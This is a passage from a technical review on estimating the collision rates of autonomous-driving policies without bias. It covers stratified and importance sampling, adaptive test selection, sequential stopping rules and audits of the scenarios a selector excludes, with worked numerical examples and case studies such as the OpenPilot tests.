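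Farid and colleagues suggest retraining the difficulty score on a rolling window of recent results, because training on past collisions "ties the difficulty scoring to the simulation and autonomy stack". With correct weights, this dependence doesn't bias the estimate, but it still affects the estimate's precision.

### An example with two strata

This example uses the Zoox totals with invented strata. A difficulty score puts 80,000 scenarios in a hard stratum and the other 720,000 in an easy one. The developer tests 20,000 from each. The score was trained on the old policy's collisions, and 1,040 of that policy's 1,300 collisions are in the hard stratum. The new policy also has 1,300 collisions, but only 400 are in the hard stratum.

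| Stratum | Scenarios | Tested | Weight | Old policy: collisions in pool | Expected in test | New policy: collisions in pool | Expected in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80,000 | 20,000 | 4 | 1,040 | 260 | 400 | 100 |
| Easy | 720,000 | 20,000 | 36 | 260 | 7.2 | 900 | 25 |
| All | 800,000 | 40,000 | | 1,300 | 267.2 | 1,300 | 125 |

Without weights, the old policy's collision rate is 267.2 in 40,000, or 0.67%, and the new policy's is 0.31%. The true rate is 0.16% for both policies, so both figures are much too high, and they wrongly make the new policy look less than half as dangerous as the old one.

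The weights remove this difference. For the old policy, 260 × 4 + 7.2 × 36 gives 1,300 collisions. For the new one, 100 × 4 + 25 × 36 also gives 1,300. These are expected values, and the result of a single test will differ from them somewhat.

### The precision still depends on the policy

The size of the typical miss follows from a Poisson approximation, which treats the number of collisions found in a stratum as having a variance equal to its mean. If stratum h contains C_h collisions and its weight is w_h, the test finds C_h/w_h of them on average. Each counts w_h times, so the stratum adds (C_h/w_h) × w_h², or C_h w_h, to the variance. The standard error of the estimated total is therefore

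√(Σ C_h w_h).

For the old policy this is √(1,040 × 4 + 260 × 36), or about 116 collisions. For the new policy it is √(400 × 4 + 900 × 36), or about 184. A simple random sample of 40,000 scenarios gives every collision a weight of 20, so its standard error is √(1,300 × 20), or about 161, for both. (The approximation ignores the fact that the tests use up a noticeable part of the pool, which would lower these figures by 2% to 5%.)

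The score therefore makes the estimate more precise for the old policy and less precise for the new one. A simple random sample would need about 77,000 scenarios to match the stratified test's precision for the old policy, but only 31,000 for the new one.

For the new policy, the stratified test finds more collisions than a random sample, 125 on average compared with 65, but it estimates the collision rate less precisely. The 25 collisions from the easy stratum account for 95% of the variance, because each counts as 36 in the estimate. Since a sampling scheme can find collisions faster and still measure their rate less precisely, the Zoox comparison of collisions found cannot show how precise a rate estimated with DICE would be.

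Tests in synthetic traffic also depend on how well the policy used to select scenarios matches the policy under test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, simulated a car that may cut in front of the tested vehicle. Their generator uses three surrogate driving models to judge which moves are dangerous, makes those moves more likely at critical moments, and weights the results by p/q. The weighted crash rate converged to the rate in ordinary simulated traffic and reached the same relative precision after 6.76 million tests instead of 121 million.

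That was a favourable case, since the tested vehicle was identical to one of the three surrogates. Including the other two protects against a poor match with a future vehicle, but Yang and colleagues report that combining surrogates also made the test less efficient. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019), an earlier theoretical analysis, likewise concludes that the test is more efficient when the surrogate is more similar to the tested vehicle.

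### Dividing the budget between strata

Fogliato and colleagues compare two rules for dividing a test budget. One, proportional allocation, tests the same fraction of every stratum. In theory, it is never less precise than simple random sampling when the strata are large, and in their image-classification experiments it was up to ten times as efficient. They therefore recommend it as the default.

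When failures are rare, however, proportional allocation barely reduces the variance. In the two-strata example the reduction would be less than 1%, because the old policy passes 98.7% of scenarios even in the hard stratum. Knowing a scenario's stratum therefore does little to predict whether the policy will fail it. A worthwhile reduction requires sampling some strata at higher rates than others.

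Neyman allocation does this by making the number of tests in a stratum proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the loss within it. For rare failures, that product is roughly √(N_h C_h). Allocation based on the old policy's collisions would put 16,000 tests in the hard stratum and 24,000 in the easy one, for a standard error of 114. Allocation based on the new policy's collisions would put about 7,300 in the hard stratum and 32,700 in the easy one, for a standard error of 156.

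The developer must choose the split before knowing where the new policy fails, so a poor guess can make the estimate worse. Fogliato and colleagues observed this on the Pascal VOC 2007 image collection. Neyman allocation assigned too few labels to the images on which the classifier seemed most confident, because the classifier's accuracy on those images varied more than predicted. On some tasks, Neyman allocation did worse than simple random sampling.

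The next table shows the standard errors for four ways of dividing 40,000 tests. The last column is for a policy with all 1,300 collisions in the easy stratum, the worst case for each split.

| Tests, hard / easy | Weights, hard / easy | Old policy | New policy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 / 36,000 (proportional) | 20 / 20 | 161 | 161 | 161 |
| 10,000 / 30,000 | 8 / 24 | 121 | 157 | 177 |
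| 20,000 / 20,000 | 4 / 36 | 116 | 184 | 216 |
| 36,000 / 4,000 | 2.2 / 180 | 222 | 404 | 484 |

The second row is the best choice for a developer who expects the new policy to fail in different scenarios from the old one. It keeps nearly all the improvement for the old policy, is slightly better than random sampling for the new one, and limits the damage if the score is useless. The last row is bad even for the old policy, because the few collisions in the easy stratum have such large weights.

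### Extreme weights and effective sample size

Very large weights can also add uncertainty that the estimated standard error doesn't reflect. An analyst who doesn't know the true number of collisions in each stratum estimates the standard error from the sample, as the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the observed failures. With 36,000 hard and 4,000 easy tests, the easy sample contains only 1.4 of the old policy's collisions on average and has about a 24% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the estimate would be around 1,040 collisions with an estimated standard error of 48, which puts it more than five standard errors below the true total of 1,300.

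Hesterberg warns that calculated standard errors may be untrustworthy even in large samples, because the weighted results can be very skewed. Owen (2018) says in the lecture *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give infinite variance. This cannot happen when scenarios are drawn from a finite pool with positive probabilities, but it can when a generator almost never produces some kinds of dangerous scenario.

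A common check is the effective sample size,

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which equals the number of scenarios if all weights are the same and falls as they become more uneven. With 20,000 tests in each stratum it is about 24,400, out of 40,000 scenarios. This number is the same for both policies because it ignores where they fail. It is too low for the old policy, whose estimate is as precise as one from 77,000 random scenarios, and too low for the new policy as well, whose equivalent is 31,000. Those two equivalents compare actual variances, which is the comparison that Elvira describes as underlying the idea of effective sample size.

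When failures are rare, applying the formula to the failures alone is more informative. In the equal split, the old policy's 267 expected failures are equivalent to 125 equally weighted ones, and the new policy's 125 are equivalent to only 50. A simple random sample would yield 65. The relative standard error is one divided by the square root of this effective number, which gives 9% for the old policy, 14% for the new policy and 12% for the random sample.

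Hesterberg also recommends checking that the weights average close to their expected value and that a few observations do not dominate the standard error calculation. If a few do, the developer should inspect those runs first, because a single false collision in the easy stratum adds 36 to the estimated total.

These checks can only use scenarios that the test included. Hesterberg points out that enormous weights may be impossible to detect if the sample contains nothing from the neglected region. Protection against this problem therefore has to come from how the sample is drawn.

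### A minimum sampling rate for every stratum

Hesterberg's solution is a defensive mixture, in which the tester draws a fraction λ of the sample from the target distribution and the rest by a more targeted method. Each scenario's sampling rate is then at least λ times its rate in a simple random sample of the same size, so its weight is at most 1/λ times its weight in that sample. For rare failures, the variance of the estimate is at most about 1/λ times the variance under simple random sampling, whatever the driving policy.

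If a developer reserves half of the budget for random scenarios, the standard error is therefore at most 41% larger than with simple random sampling. If the developer reserves only a tenth, the standard error could be about three times as large. Hesterberg generally uses values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and recommends larger values for difficult problems where the targeted method may work poorly. Applying a score trained on an old policy to a very different one is such a problem.

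With strata, the developer can get the same protection by setting a minimum sampling rate. In the equal split, the developer tests 2.8% of the easy stratum, while a simple random sample would test 5%. The ratio of these rates is 0.56, and dividing 161 by √0.56 gives the worst-case standard error of 216. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) uses a related safeguard, an exploration probability ε that keeps the test from drawing only on the scenarios ranked most critical.

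If the developer combines a random sample with a targeted one, the weights must reflect both. A hard scenario could have entered through either sample, so its inclusion probability is its total chance of selection. Weighting hard scenarios as if they could only have come from the random sample would count them several times over. Hesterberg calculates each weight regardless of which part of the mixture supplied the observation.

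A minimum sampling rate also helps when one test has to measure several things. Hesterberg simulated an electricity company's winter oil stocks and sampled heavily from winters that could produce a shortage, while drawing half of the sample from ordinary winters. For the average cost of a shortage, the inverse-probability estimate was 212 times as efficient as simple random sampling. For the average cost of holding the oil, which depends on every winter, it was about one-seventh as efficient. Self-normalising made the holding-cost estimate as efficient as random sampling and still gave a 175-fold gain for shortages.

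As in the oil study, a driving test aimed at collisions may give poor estimates of other quantities measured on the same runs, such as average journey time or passenger comfort. For those, the developer should use the self-normalised estimate or the stratified one with fixed numbers of draws, even if a different estimate is best for collisions.

A minimum sampling rate applies only to scenarios still in the pool. If an earlier filter has removed a stratum, the developer needs a separate audit of what the filter excluded.

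### Using predictions to reduce the noise

Instead of using the difficulty score to choose scenarios, a developer can use it to adjust the results afterwards. Let g_i be a prediction of the policy's loss in scenario i. The difference estimate, which Fogliato and colleagues also test, starts with the average prediction over the whole pool and corrects it with the errors found in the sample:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ g_i over the pool + (1/N) × Σ (L_i − g_i)/s_i over the selected scenarios.

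If the predictions are too low for a new policy, the second term makes up the shortfall on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the developer did not fit the predictions to the same results used to correct them.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to evaluate driving and robot-manipulation policies. It trains a neural network on simulations, logs from earlier policy versions or data from other regions, and uses the network's predictions to reduce the uncertainty of a limited real-world test. The training data can come from anywhere, but the scenarios used in the estimate must come from the target distribution. At best, the method reduced variance by 38.4%, which lowers the standard error by about a fifth.

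The gain may be much smaller for collisions. In the two-strata example, predicting each stratum's average collision rate would reduce the variance of a simple random sample by less than 1%, for the same reason that proportional allocation barely reduces it. For a larger reduction, the predictions would have to identify individual scenarios that the new policy fails.

Adjustment can help far more if much of the noise comes from uneven weights. Yang and colleagues used regression to remove variation from their mixture of surrogates, and the number of tests needed fell from 6.76 million to about 592,000. They then repeated the comparison for vehicles whose driving models differed from all three surrogates. On average, the adjustment reduced the number of tests by a further factor of between 7 and 13, with larger gains for these vehicles than for the one that matched a surrogate. Their explanation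 is that a poor match harms the unadjusted estimate more than the adjusted one. But all of these vehicles used variants of the same car-following rule, so the gain could be smaller for a fundamentally different driving policy.

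## Correcting a selection that reacts to results during testing

Developers often change a test in response to its results while it is still running. A search algorithm that finds a failure tries similar scenarios next, an engineer reruns a failed scenario to see whether it fails again, and a team short of time stops once it thinks it has enough results. Weights based on fixed sampling rates are not valid for such tests, because a scenario's chance of selection depends on how the policy did in earlier runs. Two policies tested under the same selection rule therefore face different scenarios, with different probabilities.

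### Two runs are enough to cause bias

For example, a policy might fail a scenario in half of its runs because the simulated traffic varies. Two developers each allow at most two runs. One reruns the scenario only after a failure, and the other reruns it only after a pass.

| Rule | Results | Probability | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun only after a failure | pass | 1/2 | 0 |
| | fail, pass | 1/4 | 1/2 |
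| | fail, fail | 1/4 | 1 |
| Stop at the first failure | fail | 1/2 | 1 |
| | pass, fail | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| | pass, pass | 1/4 | 0 |

The first developer measures a failure rate of 0.375 on average, which is optimistic, and the second measures 0.625, which is pessimistic. Under the first rule, a lucky pass ends the test and leaves the measured rate at zero, while an unlucky failure leads to a second run that often lowers the rate. The second rule does the reverse.

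The counts themselves are sound. Under either rule, the developer makes 1.5 runs on average and sees 0.75 failures, and 0.75/1.5 is the true rate. The bias arises because a rate based on one run counts as much as a rate based on two. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give its exact size:

bias = −Cov(measured rate, number of runs) / E[number of runs].

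The covariance is 0.1875 under the first rule and −0.1875 under the second. Dividing by 1.5 and reversing the sign gives −0.125 and +0.125.

With many scenarios, the same results can give a failure rate that is too high or too low, depending on how the developer calculates it. In an invented pool of 1,000 scenarios, a policy fails 500 of them in 50% of runs and the other 500 in 10%, so its true failure rate is 30%. The developer runs every scenario once and reruns those that fail. This takes about 1,300 runs and produces about 430 failures, or 33.1%, which is too high because the developer reruns more of the scenarios that the policy tends to fail. Calculating a rate for each scenario and averaging the 1,000 rates gives 21.5%, which is too low. Counting only the first run of each scenario gives the correct 30%.

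### Searching, stopping and choosing

The optimistic error also arises outside driving tests. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) studies procedures that repeatedly choose among several options and favour those with high averages so far. In a driving test, the options could be types of scenario and the averages the policy's failure rate in each.

The proof requires two conditions. First, all else being equal, a higher observed failure rate for a scenario type must never make the search less likely to pick that type again. Second, when the search does not pick a type, that type's results must not affect which other type it picks. Under these conditions, after a fixed number of runs, the measured failure rate is too low on average for every type whose number of runs depends on its results.

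In their smallest example, the tester runs each of two types once and then gives a third run to the type with more failures, or to type 1 if they are tied. With true failure rates p₁ and p₂, the biases are

type 1: −½ p₁(1 − p₁)p₂

type 2: −½ p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − p₁).

If both true failure rates are 50%, both measured rates average 43.75%. If both are 1%, the measured rate averages 0.995% for type 1 but only 0.51% for type 2. At 1%, the policy usually passes the first run of each type, and the tie-breaking rule gives the next run to type 1. Type 2 gets a second run only after a failure, and the policy usually passes that run, which halves the measured rate. The tie-breaking rule can thus make one type's measured failure rate about half its true rate.

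Shin and colleagues object that this result could mislead practitioners because it holds only when the option and the number of runs are chosen in advance. Stopping a test because of failures raises the measured failure rate. If a developer runs a policy with a true failure rate of p until its first failure, with no limit on the number of runs, the measured rate averages p ln(1/p)/(1 − p). For a true rate of 1%, that average is 4.7%.

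Choosing which result to report has a similar effect. A team that searches several types of scenario and reports the one with the highest failure rate tends to exaggerate that rate. Shin and colleagues prove that for lil'UCB, a search algorithm that adapts its sampling, stopping and final choice, the sample mean of the option it reports is always biased upward. A companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), gives conditions under which the sample mean still converges to the true value as data accumulate.

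### Weights that depend on the step

A tester can correct adaptive sampling by drawing each scenario at random and recording its probability at the moment of the draw. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, apply this to machine-learning models whose test data are expensive to label. In a driving test, the expensive step would be a simulation:

1. A surrogate model predicts the policy's loss in every untested scenario.
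2. The tester turns the predictions into probabilities and draws one scenario.
3. The tester runs the policy and records the loss and the probability of the draw.
4. The tester may retrain the surrogate on the new result, then returns to the first step.

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) gives the correction. At any point in the test, the policy's failures in the pool are those already found plus an unknown number among the untested scenarios. If the tester draws the next scenario with probability q and observes loss L (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), then L/q equals that unknown number on average. Adding the failures already found gives an unbiased estimate of the total, however earlier results influenced q.

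Every run supplies one such estimate, and any average of them with weights fixed in advance is also unbiased. A plain average gives too much influence to scenarios tested early. Farquhar and colleagues remove this imbalance with their Levelled Unbiased Risk Estimator (LURE). For M tests from a pool of N scenarios, it is

estimated failure rate = (1/M) × Σ v_m L_m, summed over m = 1 to M, with

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

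Here L_m is the loss in test m, and q_m is the probability with which the tester drew that scenario from the N − m + 1 still untested. A uniform draw has q_m = 1/(N − m + 1), which gives a weight of exactly 1. Scenarios that the surrogate made more likely than this weigh less than 1, and those it made less likely weigh more. The weights average 1 at every step and approach 1 as the test uses up the pool. (If M equals N, every scenario simply counts once.)

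The tester must save the probabilities q_m during the test. Recalculating them afterwards with the final version of the surrogate would give the wrong weights, because that version has been updated with the test results.

### An example with three scenarios

Scenarios A and B are left turns, and C is a straight road. The policy fails A and B but passes C, so its true failure rate is 2/3. The tester can run only two scenarios. The tester first draws A with probability 1/2, or B or C with probability 1/4 each. If the policy fails a left turn, the tester next draws the other left turn with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. Otherwise, the two remaining scenarios are equally likely.

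With N = 3 and M = 2, the formula reduces to v₁ = 1/2 + 1/(6q₁) and v₂ = 1/(2q₂).

| Order of tests | Probability | Unweighted rate | v₁ | v₂ | LURE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3/8 | 100% | 5/6 | 2/3 | 75% |
| A, C | 1/8 | 50% | 5/6 | 2 | 42% |
| B, A | 3/16 | 100% | 7/6 | 2/3 | 92% |
| B, C | 1/16 | 50% | 7/6 | 2 | 58% |
| C, A | 1/8 | 50% | 7/6 | 1 | 50% |
| C, B | 1/8 | 50% | 7/6 | 1 | 50% |
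| Average | | 78% | | | 67% |

The unweighted failure rate is too high for the first policy because the rule selects left turns disproportionately often. For a second policy that fails only C, the same rule gives an unweighted average of 31%, slightly below the true 33%. The measured gap between the two policies is therefore 47 percentage points instead of 33. The LURE estimate for the second policy averages exactly 1/3, so the gap between the LURE estimates averages the true value.

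Ordinary importance weights are not enough. Weighting each loss by 1/(N q_m) and averaging gives 54% for the first policy, because these weights do not account for the first scenario being unavailable in the second draw.

### What a good surrogate saves

Kossen and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. On the simpler image collections, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it needed about half as many. Without the weights, the estimates of the classifiers' error were clearly too high. These 2021 results concern losses much more common than collisions, so they don't predict how much active testing would help with a driving policy.

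The comparison of surrogates is probably more useful to a developer. Using a neural network's own uncertainty to choose its test images gave a less precise estimate than random sampling. A random forest, a simpler kind of model, worked best in that experiment. A surrogate identical to the model under test can never disagree with it, so it gives a low probability of selection to confident mistakes, which contribute most to the loss. A developer who selects scenarios by the driving policy's own confidence could have the same problem. A scenario in which the policy confidently overlooks a cyclist would get a low probability and, if selected, a very large weight.

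Kossen and colleagues limit the weights by giving every test point a minimum probability, which works like the minimum sampling rate for strata. If the tester makes a tenth of the draws uniformly from the untested scenarios, no LURE weight can exceed 10. Farquhar and colleagues suggest the same minimum for searches that always run the highest-ranked candidate, since these give every other candidate a probability of zero.

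### When a surrogate vehicle stands in for the real one

Tests in synthetic traffic often use a surrogate vehicle to identify dangerous situations. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, multiply the surrogate's crash probability in each scenario by how often the scenario occurs in ordinary traffic. The scenarios with the highest products form a library. With probability 1 − ε, the test draws a scenario from the library in proportion to its product. Otherwise, it draws uniformly from all other scenarios.

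If the real vehicle differs from the surrogate, the library contains "overweight" scenarios that the vehicle handles easily and omits "underweight" ones in which it is likely to crash. The underweight scenarios do more harm. Suppose 3,000 scenarios lie outside the library and ε is 0.1, so each has a 1 in 30,000 chance of being selected on each draw. If one of them makes up a thousandth of ordinary traffic, a crash in it has a weight of 30. The estimate is still correct on average, but a single crash can change it greatly.

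Feng and colleagues reduce the mismatch with an adaptive first stage. They define the dissimilarity of a scenario as the vehicle's crash probability minus the surrogate's, and each run of the vehicle gives one observation of it. Some of the first runs (they suggest half) come from outside the library, because nobody yet knows which scenarios are underweight. Gaussian process regression, which interpolates between observations and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, then predicts the dissimilarity for scenarios not yet run. The algorithm adds this prediction to the surrogate, rebuilds the library, runs the scenario predicted to improve the estimate most, and repeats.

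A second stage estimates the crash rate by sampling from the customised library. The adaptive runs have no sampling probabilities, so they should influence only the library, and ordinary importance weights then suffice for the second stage. In a case study of cars cutting in, Feng and colleagues report that the customised library sped up evaluation by a further factor of 10 to 100 over the original library. However, the case has only two variables and 3,420 scenarios after rounding. Interpolation is much harder when a scenario involves several vehicles over many seconds.

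### Adapting the analysis instead of the scenarios

The control-variate method that Yang and colleagues published in 2022 handles longer scenarios by selecting them with a mixture of three surrogates that stays fixed during the test, and adapting only the analysis to the results.

A control variate is a quantity with a known average that varies together with the result of interest. Let q_j(x) be the probability of scenario x under surrogate j's distribution and q(x) its probability under the mixture. The ratio q_j(x)/q(x) averages exactly 1 over the generated scenarios. The analyst can therefore subtract

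β_j × (q_j(x)/q(x) − 1)

from each weighted result without changing the average, whatever the value of β_j. Regression finds the values that cancel the most noise. If one surrogate resembles the real vehicle, its ratio explains much of the variation in the weighted results. The ratios of unhelpful surrogates can receive coefficients near zero.

Describing 20 seconds of driving in Yang and colleagues' overtaking scenarios takes more than 1,400 numbers. A separate ratio for every combination of surrogates over time would require 10¹⁰² terms, even with only ten surrogates and ten seconds. Yang and colleagues therefore use only the moments at which the generator changed another vehicle's behaviour, and analyse scenarios with the same number of such moments together.

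This adjustment produced the savings described earlier, an average factor of between 7 and 13 for vehicles that differed from all three surrogates.

### When a poor surrogate biases the result

Whether a mismatch affects only the precision or also the average depends on how the tester uses the surrogate.

| Use of the surrogate | Effect of a poor match |
|---|---|
| Sets recorded probabilities, all above zero | Less precision, no bias |
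| Gives some scenarios a probability of zero | Optimistic bias if the policy fails any of them |
| Supplies a control variate with coefficients fitted to other data | Less noise reduction, no bias |
| Supplies a control variate with coefficients fitted to the same results | Small bias, which Yang and colleagues call ordinarily negligible |
| Replaces runs with predictions and no correction | Bias equal to the average prediction error |

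For the second row, Farquhar and colleagues give the exact size of the error when the same scenarios stay excluded throughout. If the surrogate excludes 500 scenarios from a pool of 10,000 and the policy fails 20 of those 500, the estimate is too low by 20/10,000, or 0.2 percentage points.

The last row is most tempting when testers can run only a handful of tests. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) addresses this situation. If a tester uses ten runs to represent thousands of scenarios because they seem similar, the result's accuracy depends on whether the new policy also behaves similarly in them.

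### The OpenPilot test

Norden and colleagues argue that developers should not test successive releases on a fixed set of scenarios, because this leads to "overfitting and false confidence in safety". They showed that an adaptive search can estimate a failure rate without a surrogate vehicle, but they did not test their claim about fixed sets by running several releases on one.

They tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI, by connecting it to the CARLA simulator and placing it among five other vehicles on about a kilometre of motorway. The simulations lasted at most ten seconds each and varied in weather, starting positions and driver behaviour. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision ever fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes crashes and extremely close calls.

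The search for failures used adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It started with 450 random scenarios from a model of normal traffic. Each round ranked the scenarios by their smallest time to collision, discarded a fixed share of the safest ones, and replaced them with copies of the rest. It then altered the copies through small random steps consistent with the traffic model's probabilities. The rounds continued until the remaining scenarios reached the failure threshold.

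The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If each round kept the more dangerous half, for example, an event with a probability of 1 in 8,192 would take 13 rounds to reach. The search selects scenarios that are dangerous for the particular policy being tested, but the product accounts for how rare they are. Two releases can therefore face entirely different scenarios and still have comparable failure rates. The individually selected sets in Niu and colleagues' training method do not allow this comparison, because the method does not record how rare the selected scenarios are.

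OpenPilot failed in about 1 in 10,000 simulations, or once in 1,250 miles at the simulated speeds. For failures this rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with random sampling, but random sampling was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a generator on the failures that splitting had found and corrected its output with importance weights. With this second step, the variance was about 100 times lower than that of random sampling with the same total number of simulations.

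The reference value for splitting came from 160,000 random simulations. At the estimated failure rate, these would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value has a standard error of about 25%. That is precise enough to confirm the order of magnitude of the splitting estimate but not to detect a modest bias.

A single run of splitting can also miss a whole type of failure. Norden and colleagues note that the types it finds depend on the number of starting scenarios and on how far the random steps can move them. The estimate is unbiased over many runs, but the estimate from a run that misses a type will be too low.

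The search produced useful engineering results. Many of the crashes it found involved heavy rain or direct sunlight on the camera. In one crash, neither the perception software nor the planner failed completely on its own. The perception software correctly registered high uncertainty about the car ahead, but the planner gave this too little weight and accelerated into the car.

The figure of 1,250 miles applies to the 2019 software in a simulator, not to OpenPilot on the road. CARLA had no radar model, although most vehicles with OpenPilot used radar, and the test left out the system that monitors the driver's attention. Norden and colleagues also warn that an unrealistic traffic model biases the result no matter how good the search is.

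### Deciding when to stop

The proof that LURE is unbiased assumes a fixed number of tests. If the tester stops when the estimate looks favourable, the weighted estimate may be biased, even if the probability of every draw was recorded correctly.

Stopping once the estimate reaches a target precision is a milder form of reacting to results, but it makes the number of tests depend partly on luck. Yang and colleagues counted the tests needed until the half-width of the confidence interval fell to 30% of the estimated crash rate. Their adjusted method needed 592,000 tests with the results in their original order. When they shuffled the results 200 times, it needed an average of 1.29 million, and its advantage over the unadjusted analysis fell from a factor of 11.4 to 6.8.

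With random sampling and 90% confidence, that precision requires about 30 crashes, so the rule is nearly the same as stopping at the thirtieth crash. Dividing 30 by the number of runs overstates a small crash rate by about 3% on average. A tester who plans to stop at the k-th crash can remove this bias exactly by estimating the rate as (k − 1)/(number of runs − 1), provided k is at least 2.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its stated coverage when the number of runs is chosen in advance. A developer who instead checks the interval after every run and stops when it falls below a safety limit has many chances to be wrong. A 95% anytime-valid interval allows such checks, because the probability that it ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%.

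The developer can build such a guarantee by keeping a running score. Suppose the developer wants to show that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of randomly drawn scenarios. The score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.995/0.99, and each failure halves it. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the score does not rise on average. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the score after every run and claim success once it reaches 20.

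Reaching a score of 20 takes 595 runs if none fail, and each failure raises the number of passes needed by about 138. A fixed test would need 299 runs without a failure, but a single failure would leave the developer with no result and no valid way to continue. To get an upper confidence limit, the developer repeats the calculation for other possible failure rates, using factors suited to each, and discards every rate whose score has reached 20.

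The score also works with adaptively chosen scenarios if the tester multiplies it after each run by

1 + λ(p₀ − wL),

where p₀ is the limit to rule out, w is the importance weight of the draw from the target distribution, and λ is a positive number fixed before the draw. (This version draws with replacement, so a scenario can come up twice.) The weighted loss wL averages the true failure rate whatever happened earlier. But the score must never become negative, so λ can be at most 1/(w_max − p₀), where w_max is the largest possible weight. With a limit of 1% and weights of up to 10, even a test without failures would need about 3,000 runs. The same minimum sampling rate that protects the estimate therefore also shortens the test.

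A sequential test can also compare two policies. Shin and colleagues describe one that alternates between two options and stops when the difference in their averages crosses a boundary that narrows over time. For pass-or-fail results, with an error probability of 5% and one typical setting, the boundary is 4.8 percentage points after 1,000 runs of each policy. A one-sided test planned for exactly that many runs would require a difference of 3.7 points. Neither boundary is useful for policies that fail about 1% of the time, because both assume the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have. Comparing such policies requires a test that accounts for their smaller variance.

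A sequential test can reach a valid verdict and still mismeasure the gap between two options. In 10,000 simulated repetitions of their sequential test, Shin and colleagues found that the first option's average was too high and the second's too low, whether or not the options differed. A developer who stops as soon as the old release looks worse than the new one will therefore tend to overstate the improvement. To measure its size, the developer should run both releases on a fresh random sample, with the number of runs fixed in advance.

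## Auditing the scenarios that the selector leaves out

If a developer uses a difficulty score as a cut-off and discards nine-tenths of the pool, weighting cannot correct for the missing results, and the calculated standard error does not account for them. The developer has to sample the excluded scenarios separately.

### A precise estimate that is far too low

In the earlier example with two strata, the new policy has 1,300 collisions in a pool of 800,000 scenarios, with 400 in the hard stratum and 900 in the easy one. Suppose the developer spends all 40,000 tests on the 80,000 hard scenarios. The test finds about 200 collisions, each with a weight of 2, so the estimated total is 400 with a standard error of about 28. The true total of 1,300 is more than 30 standard errors above that estimate.

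Sampling a stratum at a very low rate is hardly better than not sampling it. If 400 of the tests go to the easy stratum, each collision found there has a weight of 1,800, but about 61% of samples of this size contain no collisions, so the estimate is again around 400.

Generated scenarios have the same problem. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove this for a normally distributed quantity with failures at both extremes and a sampler centred on only one of them. For example, suppose the quantity is the speed of a merging car, and the policy crashes if the car is at least four standard deviations faster than average or at least three slower. The true crash probability is 0.138%, almost all of it from slow cars. A sampler centred on the fast cars would produce a slow enough car about once in 800 billion draws. A test with 10,000 draws would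 therefore include only fast-car crashes. It would give an estimate of about 0.003%, with a reported standard error of only 2% of the estimate.

This estimator is technically unbiased, because any slow car drawn would have a weight of at least 485 million, which would make up the difference over trillions of draws. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) stress in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that unbiasedness therefore gives no protection in a test of realistic size.

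*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) shows that a badly chosen sampler with too few draws either finds no failures or estimates the probability of only part of the true failure region. The number of draws needed to avoid this grows exponentially with the mismatch between the sampler and the true distribution of failures. A developer cannot calculate that mismatch without knowing where the policy fails.

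### An upper bound from what the policy passed

Arief, Huang and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, estimates an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. It uses the scenarios that the policy passed to rule out failures, and treats everything it cannot rule out as a failure:

1. A search of any kind produces scenarios, and the developer records whether the policy passes each one.
2. For every pass, the method marks all scenarios that are milder in every variable as safe. If the policy copes with hard braking ahead on a slippery road, it should cope with gentler braking on a drier one.
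3. A neural network learns to separate passes from failures. The method then adjusts the network's cut-off until every scenario classified as safe lies inside the marked area.
4. The method finds the most likely scenarios in each part of the remaining region, samples around all of them, and estimates the region's total probability.

The remaining region contains every failure, so its probability is an upper bound on the true failure rate. The bound still covers any type of failure that the search overlooked. A poor network or search makes the bound looser, but not too low. The fourth step needs no further driving simulations because it uses the network's classification, not the policy's behaviour.

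The guarantee assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that making a variable more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. This is plausible for how hard the vehicle ahead brakes, but it fails for many timing variables. A pedestrian who steps out one second before the car arrives may be hit, while one who steps out much earlier or later is not, so a pass at one time does not rule out failures at another.

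The developer must also know the probability distribution of the scenario variables. The 2020 paper assumes Gaussian variables, and the 2021 version extends the theory to other distributions whose extreme values are similarly rare. The optimisation in the fourth step must find every important part of the region. Even then, the bound is an estimate, with a small chance of falling below the true rate because of sampling error. The set-up also assumes that a policy always passes or always fails a given scenario, which excludes policies whose results vary between runs.

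### What the experiments found

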